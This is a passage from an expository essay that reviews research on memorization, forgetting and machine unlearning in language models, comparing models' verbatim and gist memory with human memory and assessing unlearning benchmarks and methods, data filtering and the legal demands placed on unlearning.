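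Another of Orhan's tests avoids both problems. He trained the models on sequences of 25 random words from *Moby-Dick* and used other random sequences as foils. Neither kind of sequence had an advantage before training, and a random sequence has no gist to remember. The models still recognized the studied sequences very accurately after one exposure, so they must have stored something about the words. They didn't need to store much, since the foils shared almost no words with the studied sequences.

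Recall took more exposures. Orhan gave the models the first half of each study sentence and had them complete it. After one exposure, no model had near-perfect recall. After two, the best models completed ordinary sentences very well, but were still near chance with random words. After three, most models were nearly perfect with ordinary sentences. As in *Hubble*, the loss showed signs of memory before the models could recite the text, and as in Huang's experiments, ordinary text was easier to memorize than shuffled text.

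To measure forgetting, Orhan continued to train one model, GPT-J, on sentences from news articles. Its recall of the original sentences fell steeply over about the first 10 updates, then more slowly, and was still above chance after 100,000. Orhan compares this with how people forget Spanish they learned at school, losing much of it quickly and keeping some for decades. But the curves are similar only in shape, since one covers training updates and the other covers years. He suggests that many kinds of memory system could produce such a curve.

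The model's recognition lasted much longer than its recall. Recognition scores dropped sharply only on tests that compared studied random material with ordinary sentences, which the further training had made more likely. The model could still tell studied sentences from paraphrases and from versions with synonyms swapped in. Sachs's listeners, by contrast, soon forgot the form of a sentence but remembered its meaning. So the model, unlike people, may not lose wording first. The synonym scores are weak evidence for this, because a preference the model had before training could keep them high even after it had forgotten the sentences.

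Orhan's use of loss also makes the comparison less direct. Shepard's participants said which sentence they had seen, while Orhan counted a tiny difference in loss as recognition, even if the model would have answered wrongly when asked. The models are old and small by current standards, and none had the additional training that turns a model into a chatbot. The two studies also used different sentences, although Orhan notes that Shepard's were shorter and simpler, which should have helped the people.

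### Tests with the text in the context

Current models hardly forget anything when the study material is in their context. In *Simulating Human Memory with Language Models*, Wang, Tomlin and colleagues (2026) gave ten memory tests to 50 people and nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. The tests ranged from repeating digits to retelling a story and finding routes on a memorized map. The models scored near the maximum on all of them. They repeated sequences of up to 20 digits without error, while people averaged 6.88.

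The text disappeared before people answered, but the models could still use it. The story test also distinguishes poorly between verbatim and gist memory. Its main score measures how similar a retelling is to the original in meaning, so a good paraphrase can score almost as well as an exact copy.

Telling the models to imitate people with limited memory usually made little difference. Wang and colleagues had more success with a program that made the model summarize the material in at most four notes, then answer from the notes alone. They measured how closely the models' scores matched people's with

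similarity = 1 − ∫ |F(t) − G(t)| dt

where F(t) is the share of people who score t or less, G(t) is the same share for the model, and scores run from 0 to 1. If a model always gets the maximum, the integral is simply the average distance of people's scores from the maximum. With a maximum of 20 digits, that is (20 − 6.88)/20, or about 0.66, so the similarity is 0.34. The notes raised similarity on this test by as much as 0.61, which would make the match almost perfect.

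Even when models forgot as much as people did, they made different kinds of errors. Models told to imitate a limited memory often repeated the whole sequence with one or two wrong digits in the middle. Of their incorrect answers, 87% had the right number of digits, compared with 55% of people's. Models that relied on notes often stopped early, for example after five digits of eight. After one wrong digit, people got the next one wrong 71% of the time, compared with 56% for the imitating models and 94% for the models with notes.

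A model that can retrieve text from its context also won't necessarily use it well. In *Strong Memory, Weak Control*, De Langis, Park and colleagues (2026) found signs that models have trouble suppressing automatic responses and adapting when information changes.

### Word lists in the context

In *Analyzing Memory Effects in Large Language Models*, Cao, Schooler and Zafarani (2025) put 120 words from eight DRM lists in GPT-4.1's context and asked which test words had been on the lists. The model recognized every studied word, even after solving math problems. It also falsely recognized 11.4% of the missing theme words, such as "sleep", and 5.3% of other unstudied words.

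Similar meaning may have had some effect, since the first rate is about twice the second. But people accept the missing words about as often as the studied ones, while GPT-4.1 rejected nearly nine out of ten missing words. Two smaller models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, rejected all of them. These results are better evidence of a difference between language models and people, although Cao and colleagues list them among the similarities.

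The models made more errors when familiar parts appeared in the wrong combination. For example, if a list includes "The lawyer is in the park" and "The judge is in the bank," the false test sentence "The lawyer is in the bank" contains only studied words. Rejecting it requires remembering which person was in which place. People find this harder when each person and place appears in several facts, a pattern called the fan effect.

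To test this without letting the model rely on meaning, Cao and colleagues invented names for objects and locations and put each name in between 1 and 20 facts. GPT-4.1 wrongly accepted 17% of recombined facts when each name appeared in one fact and 53% when each appeared in 20, but it still recognized at least 97% of the real facts. In a 1983 experiment on people, false acceptance rose from 9% to 22% as the number of facts rose from one to four, and recognition of real facts did not consistently decline.

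This similarity is more convincing than the word-list result, but it isn't evidence of gist memory, because the invented names had no meaning to remember. Cao and colleagues suggest that a foil seems familiar when its parts match many studied facts, as in Hintzman's MINERVA 2, but they haven't yet fitted such a model to the data. The errors also became much more common as earlier questions filled the context, so some may come from the difficulty of using a very long context.

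Models may make so few gist errors because attention gives them access to the exact words in the context. Hybrid models also have a recurrent state, a fixed-size summary that they update as they process text. *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models* (2026) reports tests of hybrid models on word lists with only attention or only the recurrent state available. The table shows how often the models answered that a word was on the list.

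| Model | Complete model, associated but absent | Recurrent state only, associated but absent | Recurrent state only, unrelated and absent | Recurrent state only, present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0% | 87% | 10% | 98% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0% | 89% | 1% | 93% |
| Falcon-H1-3B | 0% | 45% | 0% | 72% |
| Falcon-H1-7B | 0% | 99% | 18% | 99% |

With only the summary, the models accepted many associated words but few unrelated ones, much as people do on DRM lists. With only attention, three of the four models accepted no more than 5% of associated words. The fourth, Falcon-H1-7B, accepted 60% of them, but also 56% of unrelated words, so its high rate mostly reflects a bias toward answering yes.

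Of these tests, this experiment comes closest to separating something like gist memory from something like verbatim memory inside a model. The separation is incomplete because the summary also let the models recognize most of the words that were present. Removing one of the two parts also makes a model work in a way it may not have been trained for. Still, the experiment suggests that a language model can make humanlike gist errors when it has to rely on a compressed record, even though the complete model makes none.

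### What a similarity threshold shows

Barman, Starenky and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Forgetting*, report a much closer match with people, but they didn't ask a chatbot to remember anything. They used an embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Search programs use these lists to find relevant documents. The usual measure of similarity between two lists, a and b, is the cosine of the angle between them:

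similarity = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

It equals 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

Barman and colleagues embedded the words of 24 DRM lists, including the missing theme words, and counted a word as "remembered" if its similarity was at least 0.82. They chose this threshold because it excluded every unrelated word. The program accepted 58.3% of the missing theme words, compared with about 55% for people. They conclude that false memories are already present in the geometry of meaning, and that people's false memories arise from a similar mechanism.

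The close match is less impressive than it seems. Each list has one missing word, so 58.3% is 14 out of 24, and a single word changes the result by about four percentage points. The human figure also varies, and Abadie and Rousselle cite one of 81%. Barman and colleagues didn't adjust the threshold to match people, but they acknowledge that it is a convention with no special theoretical status. If one unrelated word had had a slightly higher similarity, they would have had to raise the threshold, and fewer missing words would have passed.

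The program could also avoid these errors by comparing a test word with each stored word separately. A studied word has a similarity of exactly 1 to its own stored copy, so a threshold just below 1 would accept every studied word and reject every unstudied one. The false memories therefore depend on a rule that accepts near matches even though exact ones are available. People may need such a rule because their records are incomplete.

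The more solid result is that, across a wide range of thresholds, the missing words were more similar to the lists than unrelated words were. This is expected, since designers want an embedding model to place "sleep" close to "bed". The result shows that similarity of meaning is enough to produce this pattern of errors without a separate gist trace, as work with MINERVA 2 had already suggested, though people may judge words differently. It is also weak evidence about chatbots, which can use the same kind of similarity and still reject the missing words, as GPT-4.1 mostly did.

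Barman and colleagues also simulated forgetting. They made stored facts harder to retrieve as they aged, using the formula

score = similarity × (1 + βt)^(−ψ)

where t is the age of the fact, and β and ψ control how fast the score falls. This produced almost no forgetting until they added 10,000 competing sentences, after which the forgetting curve was about as steep as people's. That supports the idea that competition between memories matters more than age, at least in this system. But they looked for settings that produced a humanlike curve, so the close match is not an independent prediction. The result matters most for programs that search large collections of notes by similarity. The researchers have a financial interest in a company, Dynamis Labs, whose online repository holds the code for the study.

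### Models that remember too much to read like people

Psychologists also use language models to study reading. People take longer over words they don't expect, so a model's probabilities can help predict reading times. The usual measure is surprisal, another name for a model's loss on a single token. Until about 2022, models that were better at predicting the next word were also better at predicting reading times. Among more recent models, the relationship has reversed.

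*To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* (Oh and Linzen, 2026) proposes the explanation that the models now remember too much. A large model can probably predict that "Tupelo" comes after "Elvis Presley was born in the city of", but a person may not be able to. A child has encountered at most about 100 million words by the age of 12, while Llama 3 was trained on as many as 15 trillion, and models also retain more of what they read. In one analysis of reading times, proper names were much more predictable for the models than for people, and the gap was widest for the largest models.

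Oh and Linzen also hypothesize that models put more of their probability than people do on the exact word and less on words with similar meanings, a difference that resembles the one between verbatim and gist memory. A reader who has forgotten "Tupelo" still expects a city, so a plausible but wrong city is easier to read than an unrelated word. One remedy Oh and Linzen propose is to train models with a loss that gives partial credit for words close in meaning to the right one.

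People and models also differ in how they use memory of the context. In *Humans and language models diverge when predicting repeating text*, Vaidya, Turek and Huth (2023) showed 100 people passages of 40 to 100 words from spoken stories, repeated each passage up to three times, and asked them at intervals to guess the next word. GPT-2 did the same task. On the first presentation of one passage, the words people guessed correctly were mostly those GPT-2 also got right (correlation 0.87). The correlation fell to 0.24 on the second presentation and 0.05 on the third, because the model could copy from the earlier presentation almost perfectly while people improved only gradually.

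Vaidya and colleagues traced the copying to parts of the model that find an earlier occurrence of the current word and retrieve what followed it. They then made one layer give more weight to recent words, with the weight falling with distance roughly as human memory fades with time. This brought the model's accuracy on repeated passages closer to people's, including on passages they hadn't used to set the weighting. This is better evidence than the correlations in the reading studies, because they changed the model's memory and its behavior became more human.

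Oh and Linzen acknowledge that the evidence from reading times is preliminary and mostly correlational. Larger models differ from smaller ones in many ways besides memory, and limiting a model's access to earlier words hasn't improved its predictions of reading times in every study. To test whether long-term memory is the explanation, they recommend measuring how long people take to read sentences about real people and places, then asking those readers whether they already knew the facts. If it is, the models' predictions should be least accurate for readers who didn't know them.

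A model can still predict what people will remember without having a similar memory. *Towards a psychology of machines* (Ulakci, 2025) reports that GPT-4 and Gemini rated how memorable certain confusing sentences were, and that their ratings agreed well with how 85 people did on a surprise recognition test. One sentence was "Because Bill drinks wine is never kept in the house", which readers saw after a sentence about either Bill's alcoholism or his golf. The comparison tests what the models have learned about sentences and people, not how well the models remember the sentences.

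### The missing experiment

None of these studies separates verbatim memory from gist memory in a model's weights. Orhan tested memory in the weights, but used foils that mainly measure how exact that memory is. The word-list studies used foils related in meaning, but left the list in the model's context. Conjoint recognition would separate the two kinds of memory, but nobody seems to have applied it to texts a model holds only in its weights. Jiang and Ferraro's "verbatim" and "gist" prompts resemble the instructions in conjoint recognition, but their study used no foils.

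Such an experiment could begin with several hundred sentences about invented events, such as "Maria left the milk on the counter overnight". Researchers would train models on these sentences, then test them with the originals, paraphrases, sentences that change the event, and unrelated sentences. A paraphrase might be "The milk stood on Maria's worktop all night", and a changed version would put the milk on her windowsill. Neither "worktop" nor "windowsill" appears in the original, so to favor the paraphrase, a model would need to have learned where the milk was, not just recognize a word. Researchers would train other models on the paraphrases or the changed versions instead, so that no sentence had an advantage because of its style.

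The models would take a conjoint recognition test under each of its three instructions, with paraphrases as the related foils. The equations used for people would then separate recollection rejection and phantom recollection from vague gist, and responses to the unrelated sentences would provide an estimate of guessing.

The main difficulty is that a model may be unable to identify what it trained on. Predicting the next word doesn't require a record of which sentences it has seen, so it might answer "no" when asked about a sentence it could reproduce. Researchers could train it on the task with one set of sentences and test it on another. They could also avoid questions by adding the changed version to the paraphrase test that Zhang and colleagues suggested.

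Suppose training on the original lowers the loss by 1.5 on the original, 0.6 on the paraphrase and 0.4 on the changed version. The 0.9 difference between the first two would come mainly from memory for the wording. The 0.2 difference between the paraphrase and the changed version would reflect memory of what happened to the milk, and the remaining 0.4 would come from things all three share, such as Maria's name.

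Repeating the measurements while the model trained on other text would show whether its verbatim or gist memory lasts longer. If models forget as people do, the 0.9 for verbatim memory should shrink faster than the 0.2 for gist. Orhan's results give some reason to expect otherwise, since his model could still tell sentences from their paraphrases long after it had lost most of its ability to recite them.

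## What does it take to make a model forget?

A model that keeps training on new text gradually loses some of what it had stored, without anyone choosing what. Machine unlearning is an attempt to make a model forget specific material. *MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes the goal as a model that responds as if it had never been trained on the unwanted texts. One motive is privacy law, since the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets people demand that companies delete their personal data. Authors want unlearning as a way to protect their copyrights, and AI developers want it as a way to remove hazardous knowledge.

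These groups want to remove different things. Suppose Maria asks a company to make its model forget the sentence "Maria left the milk on the counter overnight, and by morning it had turned sour". The company could stop the model from reciting the sentence, but the model might still answer "on the counter" when asked where she left the milk. Even if the model lost both the wording and that fact, it could infer roughly what happened from a neighbor's post about the smell of sour milk in Maria's kitchen after a warm night. To prevent that inference, the company would also have to remove either the neighbor's post or the general knowledge that milk spoils, which comes from thousands of texts and has nothing to do with Maria.

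The surest way to undo a text's influence on the weights is to train a new model without it. That is usually too expensive, so researchers mostly look for cheaper approximations that change an existing model. These methods usually need a forget set of texts to remove and a retain set of material the model should retain.

### How the methods work

Gradient ascent is ordinary training in reverse: it shifts the weights in the direction that raises the loss on the forget set. The loss has no upper limit, so nothing stops this process before the model produces nonsense. A common remedy is to train on the retain set at the same time, with the combined loss

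L = −L(forget) + α × L(retain)

where α controls how much weight the retained material gets.

Negative preference optimization (NPO) adapts a technique for training chatbots on pairs of better and worse answers, and treats every text in the forget set as a worse answer. If r is the text's current probability divided by its probability in the original model, the loss is

(2/β) × log(1 + r^β)

The push against the text is then 2r^β/(1 + r^β) times as strong as in gradient ascent. This factor starts at 1 and shrinks as the text becomes less likely. With β = 0.1, the value used in *MUSE*, it falls to 0.18 once the text is ten billion times less likely than before. A 50-token passage reaches that point if the probability of each token falls by only 37%.

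Another method, representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), pushes the activations in certain layers toward a random direction when the model processes a text from the forget set, so the later layers receive little usable information. It keeps the activations for retained texts close to their original values.

Two other methods begin by training a copy of the model on the forget set until it overfits. The task-vector method subtracts the resulting change in the weights from the original model. "Who's Harry Potter", named after the books its inventors wanted to remove, compares the two models' predictions instead:

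p(new) = p(original) − α × [p(copy) − p(original)]

If the original model gives "Hogwarts" a probability of 40% and the copy gives it 60%, then with α = 1 the new probability is 20%. Lee, Huang and colleagues tested a version that does this calculation as the model generates text. It doesn't change the original weights, so it can't remove anything from them, however well it scores.

### Separate scores for wording and facts

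An earlier benchmark, TOFU, consisted of 20 questions and answers about each of 200 invented authors. It tested only whether a model could still answer the questions, so it couldn't show what happened to memory for wording. *MUSE* tests memory for both wording and facts. To test memory for wording, the researchers give the model the beginning of a text from the forget set and measure how much its continuation overlaps with the real one. To test memory for facts, they ask questions about the text and measure how much the model's answers overlap with the correct ones. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (2025) describes the two scores as measures of literal and semantic recall, which is close to the distinction between verbatim and gist memory.

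Lee, Huang and colleagues fine-tuned one model with 7 billion weights on BBC news articles and another on the Harry Potter novels and articles from a fan encyclopedia. They tried to remove some of the news articles from the first model and the novels from the second. Scores in the table are out of 100. "Kept" is the score on questions about retained material, and "matching" means keeping the model's predictions on that material close to the original.

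| Method | News: wording | News: facts | News: kept | Books: wording | Books: facts | Books: kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 58.4 | 63.9 | 55.2 | 99.8 | 59.4 | 66.9 |
| Trained without the forget set | 20.8 | 33.1 | 55.0 | 14.3 | 28.9 | 74.5 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Gradient ascent + retain training | 4.9 | 31.0 | 27.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 10.7 |
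| Gradient ascent + matching | 27.4 | 50.2 | 44.8 | 16.0 | 21.9 | 37.2 |
| NPO | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| NPO + retain training | 1.2 | 54.6 | 40.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 22.8 |
| NPO + matching | 26.9 | 49.0 | 45.4 | 17.0 | 25.0 | 44.6 |
| Task vectors | 57.2 | 66.2 | 55.8 | 99.7 | 52.4 | 64.7 |
| Who's Harry Potter | 19.7 | 21.2 | 28.3 | 18.0 | 55.7 | 63.6 |

A model that never trained on the news articles scores 20.8 for wording, because any sensible continuation shares some words with the real one. A score of zero therefore doesn't show successful forgetting. Gradient ascent and NPO on their own reach zero by ruining the model, which also scores zero on everything it should have kept.

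The table also shows that a model can lose the wording of a text and keep most of the facts. NPO with retain training lowered the wording score for news from 58.4 to 1.2, but the facts score only from 63.9 to 54.6. Who's Harry Potter had much the same effect on the novels. Every method that lowered the facts score to the level of a model trained without the forget set also lowered the score for retained material by a third or more. Task vectors changed the scores very little, although Lee, Huang and colleagues describe them in their introduction as especially effective.

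The facts score measures some verbatim memory as well as gist. For example, one question about the novels is what Aunt Petunia tells her son, and the correct answer is her exact line about the frying pan. A question about which post a member of parliament was appointed to is a better test of gist, because the answer could be worded in many ways.

People also lose wording before meaning, but the similarity to the NPO result is fairly superficial. NPO lowers the probability of particular strings of words, so we would expect it to affect wording most. Who's Harry Potter removed wording and spared facts in the novels but reduced both in the news articles, so the pattern depends on the method and the material rather than on a general tendency of models to forget wording first.

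*MUSE* also tests whether someone could tell that a text had been in the training data. A low loss on a patient's record would suggest the model had trained on it, and an unusually high loss would suggest somebody had tried to remove it. Most methods left the loss clearly too low or too high. The best result for news came from plain gradient ascent, which had destroyed the model. *EvoMU* (2026) warns that the underlying measure can vary considerably between samples of texts.

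With these methods, performance on retained material also fell as the forget set grew from 0.8 million to 3.3 million tokens, and fell again when the researchers made four removals in a row. Newer methods score better overall. *GROM* (2026) reports a summary score of 55.93 on the news test for a method that edits the model once instead of training it further, compared with 49.81 for an NPO variant called SimNPO. But a summary score can't show whether a method removed the facts or only the wording.

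### Blocking one passage

If the only problem is that a model recites a certain passage, a developer can try to change just the weights that produce it. *Output Vector Editing for Memorization Mitigation in Large Language Models* (Hakimi, Lei and colleagues, 2026) does this with individual neurons in the feed-forward blocks. Each neuron multiplies a fixed list of numbers, its output vector, by its activation and adds the result to the model's internal state, which makes some tokens more likely and others less likely. Output vector editing changes the list so that the neuron makes one token of the passage less likely, with as little effect as possible on other tokens. Switching the neuron off would also remove whatever it contributes to other texts.

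In one example of output vector editing, the model sees "It is a truth universally acknowledged, that a" and, after the edit, no longer continues with Jane Austen's words. The researchers tested the method on 634 passages that the model OLMo-7B could reproduce, making at most five changes for each. Afterwards, 24% of the passages still appeared in at least one of 21 attempts. Allowing 20 changes per passage lowered this to 2%. An earlier method, REVS, left 32% recoverable and needed an average of 376 changes.

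The number of attempts affects which method looks better. When the model always chose the most probable token, REVS left 12.6% of passages recoverable and output vector editing left 14.5%. Output vector editing did better only in the fuller test. A developer who checks a single output could therefore overestimate how well an edit works and choose the wrong method.

Editing fewer neurons didn't reduce the damage. With five changes per passage, output vector editing disrupted 19% of test predictions where the edited tokens were the right answer in another context, compared with 4% for REVS. With 20 changes, it disrupted 53%. The damage also grew as more passages were edited. After edits for 50 passages, perplexity on Wikipedia text had risen by 1.3 from 16.6. After 100, it had risen by 53 on average, ranging from 1.5 to 108 depending on the order of the edits. REVS raised it by 2.1. On three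 other models, REVS also left fewer passages recoverable.

Hakimi and colleagues don't claim to have removed the underlying information, and their test wouldn't detect a paraphrase. The edited model could well still explain that *Pride and Prejudice* opens with a remark about rich single men needing wives.

### Hidden or gone?

Someone who can't recall an old phone number may recognize it immediately. In 1992, the psychologists Robert and Elizabeth Bjork distinguished a memory's storage strength (how well a person has learned it) from its retrieval strength (how easily it currently comes to mind). In their theory, ordinary forgetting lowers retrieval strength but leaves storage strength intact. This suggests asking whether an unlearning method removes information from a model's weights or only makes it harder to retrieve.

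Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, give removal an exact definition. The World Health Organization was founded in 1948. If an unlearning method has truly removed that fact, the final weights should be no different, apart from chance variation, from what they would have been if the year had been 1949. In the notation of information theory,

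I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where Y is the correct answer, U(θ) is the set of weights after unlearning, and I is the information that one carries about the other.

Nobody can check directly whether unlearning has removed facts from a model's weights or only hidden them, so Deeb and Roger tested this indirectly. They applied an unlearning method to a set of unrelated facts, such as the years of major events, then retrained the model on four-fifths of them and tested it on the rest. Learning the year of one event doesn't reveal the year of another, so if the model regains the answers it wasn't retrained on, they must still have been in its weights.

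The researchers tried gradient ascent with retain training, RMU, and training on false answers, mainly with an 8-billion-weight Llama 3 model. After further training, the unlearned models' accuracy on facts learned in pretraining was at least 88% of what the original model achieved with the same training. That ratio somewhat overstates the recovery, because the questions had four options and guessing would get 25% right. If the original model scored 70%, for example, an unlearned model at 88% of that would score about 62%, which is only 81% as far above chance. Even so, most of the information was evidently still in the models. In one experiment with RMU, the researchers made the unlearning so strong that performance on retained material fell to 25%, yet the supposedly forgotten facts could still be recovered.

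Unlearning had different results on facts the model had learned in fine-tuning. The researchers taught it invented birth years for invented people, then applied three unlearning methods. Most of the information was still recoverable after RMU, but after the other two methods the model regained less than 35% of the original accuracy, which could be little better than guessing. This was only one set of facts, but the result casts doubt on *MUSE*, which also teaches its material by fine-tuning. A method that does well on *MUSE* may do worse on a book the model learned in pretraining.

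The test can prove that information remains but not that it is gone. Deeb and Roger point out that a method could hide each fact in a different part of the model, in which case training on some facts might not bring back the others.

Simpler tests also recover much of the supposedly forgotten material. Doshi and Stickland (2024), in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, found that rephrasing a question or adding a few examples to the prompt could raise accuracy on this material more than tenfold. Training on unrelated data restored accuracy almost completely. Similarly, Huang, Yang and Potts recovered passages after unlearning by altering the prompts, and *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* found that fine-tuning brought back the text of books.

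A benchmark that measured a model's outputs perfectly could still miss information hidden in the model. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) trained one small model on English and Korean and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to match the English-only model's predictions in both languages, until their outputs were almost indistinguishable. But when they trained both models on Korean, the formerly bilingual one learned it much faster. They found the same when they repeated the experiment with multiplication and division in place of Korean.

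Psychologists have used this kind of evidence since the 1880s, when Hermann Ebbinghaus measured how much less time he needed to relearn lists of syllables he could no longer recite. The result shows a problem with the usual definition of unlearning, because a model can behave as though it had never trained on certain data and still contain much of what it learned from them. In *OpenUnlearning*, a project to standardize the tests, Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025) say it is still difficult to measure reliably whether unlearning has occurred.

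The Bjorks' distinction is helpful here, but their explanation of forgetting doesn't apply to models. It concerns memories that people stop using and that compete with newer ones. An unlearning method deliberately trains a model not to produce a particular text, which is more like coaching a witness to avoid a subject. The Bjorks also hold that storage strength never declines, but a developer can erase what a model has stored by overwriting its weights with random numbers.

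### Copying the behavior into a new model

Lee, Foote and colleagues use this difference. In distillation, developers train one model to imitate another's predictions, usually to get a model that is smaller and cheaper to run. If they first apply an unlearning method to the old model and then distill it into a model with random weights, the new model learns only from the old one's outputs, so it can't pick up information that doesn't affect them. In some of the experiments, the new model took about as long to learn Korean or multiplication as one that had never trained on it.

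This costs roughly as much as training a model from scratch, so Lee, Foote and colleagues also tested a cheaper version. They damage the weights of the unlearned model and then repair it by distillation. The damaged weights are

θ(damaged) = (1 − α) × θ(unlearned) + αβN

where N is a set of random weights, β controls the amount of noise and α controls how much of the old model survives. With α = 0 nothing changes, and with α = β = 1 the model starts again from random weights. A higher α made the forgotten ability harder to relearn but also made the repair more expensive. At its strongest setting, the method was as resistant to relearning as a model trained from scratch on perfectly filtered data. It used 60–80% as much computation, and required labels for only 0.01% of the training data.

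The results were weaker with Gemma 2 2B, a Google model from which the researchers tried to remove hazardous knowledge. Distillation slowed relearning, but scores on a test of general knowledge fell by an average of 4.88%, and other methods had a similar trade-off. One possible reason is that the researchers distilled the model on only 0.015% as much text as its original training used. All these experiments concern whole subjects or abilities, so they don't show how well distillation would remove a single novel or a fact about one person.

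### Making memorized text easier to delete

Another approach is to prepare for deletion before training begins. Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025), in *Memorization Sinks*, first examined why text is so hard to delete after training. They trained a model on 20,000 children's stories plus 100 others repeated 128 times each. In a second version, they attached a string of random tokens to each of the 100 stories. Removing the neurons most responsible for the memorized text harmed the model less when that text was random than when it was an ordinary story. This supports the view that reciting natural text draws on general language ability.

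One way to make a model forget repeated texts is to let them change only a reserved group of neurons and delete that group later. A model trained this way learned less overall, because its other neurons couldn't learn anything from those texts. Deleting the reserved neurons still harmed the model, because the rest of it had come to depend on them.

Memorization sinks are a more flexible version of the same idea. In the main small-scale experiment, 70% of the neurons in each feed-forward block were active for every text. The remaining 30% were sinks, and each text's identification number switched on the same subset of sinks every time the text appeared. General patterns build up in the shared neurons because many texts reinforce them. Details specific to one text tend to fade from the shared neurons as training on other texts overwrites them, but they last longer in the sinks, which fewer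 texts use. After training, the developer deletes all the sinks.

Ghosal and colleagues tried this with models of 360 million and 1.7 billion weights, trained on 1 billion and 2 billion tokens. Models trained the ordinary way predicted repeated stories far better than new ones. Deleting the sinks closed at least half of that gap, and the models predicted new stories about as well as ordinarily trained models did. They also did at least as well as models trained on each story only once, so they kept the benefit of the repetition.

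However, up to half of the gap remained, and the researchers haven't tested whether someone could still extract the stories. The method also depends on recognizing copies of the same text. It worked when 10% of the copies had the wrong identification number but much less well when 50% did. Near-copies could therefore be a serious problem, since most web collections contain many of them. And because many texts share each sink, a company couldn't easily delete one author's book without affecting other texts.

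If the explanation of the sinks is right, they should collect whatever is specific to a text, including its facts. Removing the sinks would then erase the knowledge that Maria left her milk on the counter, along with the wording of the sentence, but not the knowledge that milk spoils. But Ghosal and colleagues measured only how well the models predicted the texts, so this remains to be tested.

### Leaving the text out

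The most reliable method is not to train on the material at all. Even removing duplicates helps. Gan and colleagues describe research in which models retrained on deduplicated text were much less vulnerable to privacy attacks. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed documents related to hazardous biology before training models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens. They used a list of keywords to flag about 8% of the documents. In one version they discarded all of these, and in another they used a small classifier to keep the harmless ones in the data for the last stage of training. The filtering took less than 1% of the computation needed for training.

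The filtered models did much worse on questions about the removed subject, sometimes no better than chance, but about as well as before on other subjects. When O'Brien and colleagues trained them on up to 300 million tokens of text about the removed subject, the effect of filtering lasted more than ten times as long as that of safeguards added after training. Deeb and Roger's models, by comparison, regained most of their lost facts after training on a few hundred others.

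Filtering the training data affects only what is in the weights. When the researchers put a passage containing the answer in the context, the filtered models could use it. A chatbot that searches the web might supply information its developers had left out of its training. Adding a safeguard after training reduced this problem, but none of the combinations the researchers tested withstood both further training and access to the relevant text.

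Filtering also seems to work better for some targets than for others. Removing toxic text from the training data has not consistently made models harder to turn toxic. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that precise scientific knowledge comes from a small share of the training documents, whereas a tendency such as rudeness doesn't require any particular knowledge. This is a hypothesis, and their evidence comes from multiple-choice tests of fairly small models that had not been trained as chatbots.

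The main practical limitation is timing. A developer can decide in advance to leave out a branch of biology, but Maria may not discover that a model contains her sentence until after its release.

### What the law can ask for

Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) argue in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* that policymakers often expect more from unlearning than any method can provide. They distinguish between removing the influence of certain data on a model and suppressing certain content in its outputs. A company can do either without the other. A person who asks a company to delete her data under the GDPR may not be asking for any change in the model's outputs, while a film studio may care only about the outputs.

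Their central argument is that even perfect removal doesn't guarantee what a model will output. A company could retrain an image generator without any copyrighted pictures of Spider-Man, and the new model might still draw something that looks like him, because models can combine what they learned from other material. The company also can't search its training data for "Spider-Man" as a concept and be sure of finding everything that contributes to it. Suppressing the outputs has different problems, because no filter catches everything and whether an output is harmful can depend on what somebody later does with it.

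*MUSE* supports the point about removal. A model trained on the Harry Potter fan encyclopedia but never on the novels still scored 28.9 on questions about the novels, compared with 59.4 for the model that had trained on the novels. But the argument is much stronger for famous characters than for private individuals. If Maria's sentence is the only text that mentions where she left her milk, a model trained without it could only guess.

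The law arguably doesn't always need a guarantee. Deeb and Roger acknowledge that safety may only require making information hard enough to extract, though they add that people tend to overestimate how hard extraction is. O'Brien's results also show that removing data on a well-defined subject can have a large and lasting effect on outputs. Bogen and colleagues accept that unlearning can have limited benefits and recommend that policymakers think in terms of reasonable best efforts. The disagreement is therefore more about whether a company that has used one of these methods can say it has complied with the law than about whether the methods are useful.

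Experts still disagree about whether the GDPR's right to have personal data erased applies to a model's weights. If it does, and only retraining counts as erasure, companies could combine many people's requests into one training run, as Bogen and colleagues suggest. But Lee, Huang and colleagues put the deadline for each request at 30 days, and pretraining a large model can take longer than that.

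## What do the findings mean for claims about what models know?

Three claims often made about what language models know are true in some cases but false in general. The first is that a model with a high test score must understand the subject. The second is that models only recite their training text. The third, made by AI companies facing copyright disputes, is that models learn from text much as people do, without keeping copies of it.

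### Scores that depend on names

If a model understands a scene from a television series, changing the characters' names should make little difference. Jiang and Ferraro used this idea to test three models on six benchmarks about characters in television series, films and novels. They replaced the main characters' names with Chinese ones, so that Sheldon became Jie Zhang, and left the rest of the text unchanged. They expected this to block verbatim memory of the scripts while preserving the gist. The table shows scores out of 100 before and after the change.

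| Task | GPT-4o | Llama 3.3 70B | DeepSeek V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing who is speaking | 78.2 → 32.0 | 61.4 → 31.9 | 60.8 → 29.7 |
| Finding mentions of the criminal | 50.1 → 32.9 | 48.3 → 34.7 | 45.1 → 29.8 |
| Summarizing an episode | 37.5 → 28.7 | 40.1 → 25.9 | 35.6 → 19.3 |
| Working out whom a word refers to | 58.3 → 49.6 | 56.7 → 48.3 | 47.4 → 34.6 |
| Answering questions about a scene | 44.3 → 38.6 | 45.7 → 42.9 | 42.8 → 39.4 |
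| Inferring personality | 56.0 → 52.0 | 62.0 → 46.0 | 44.0 → 40.0 |

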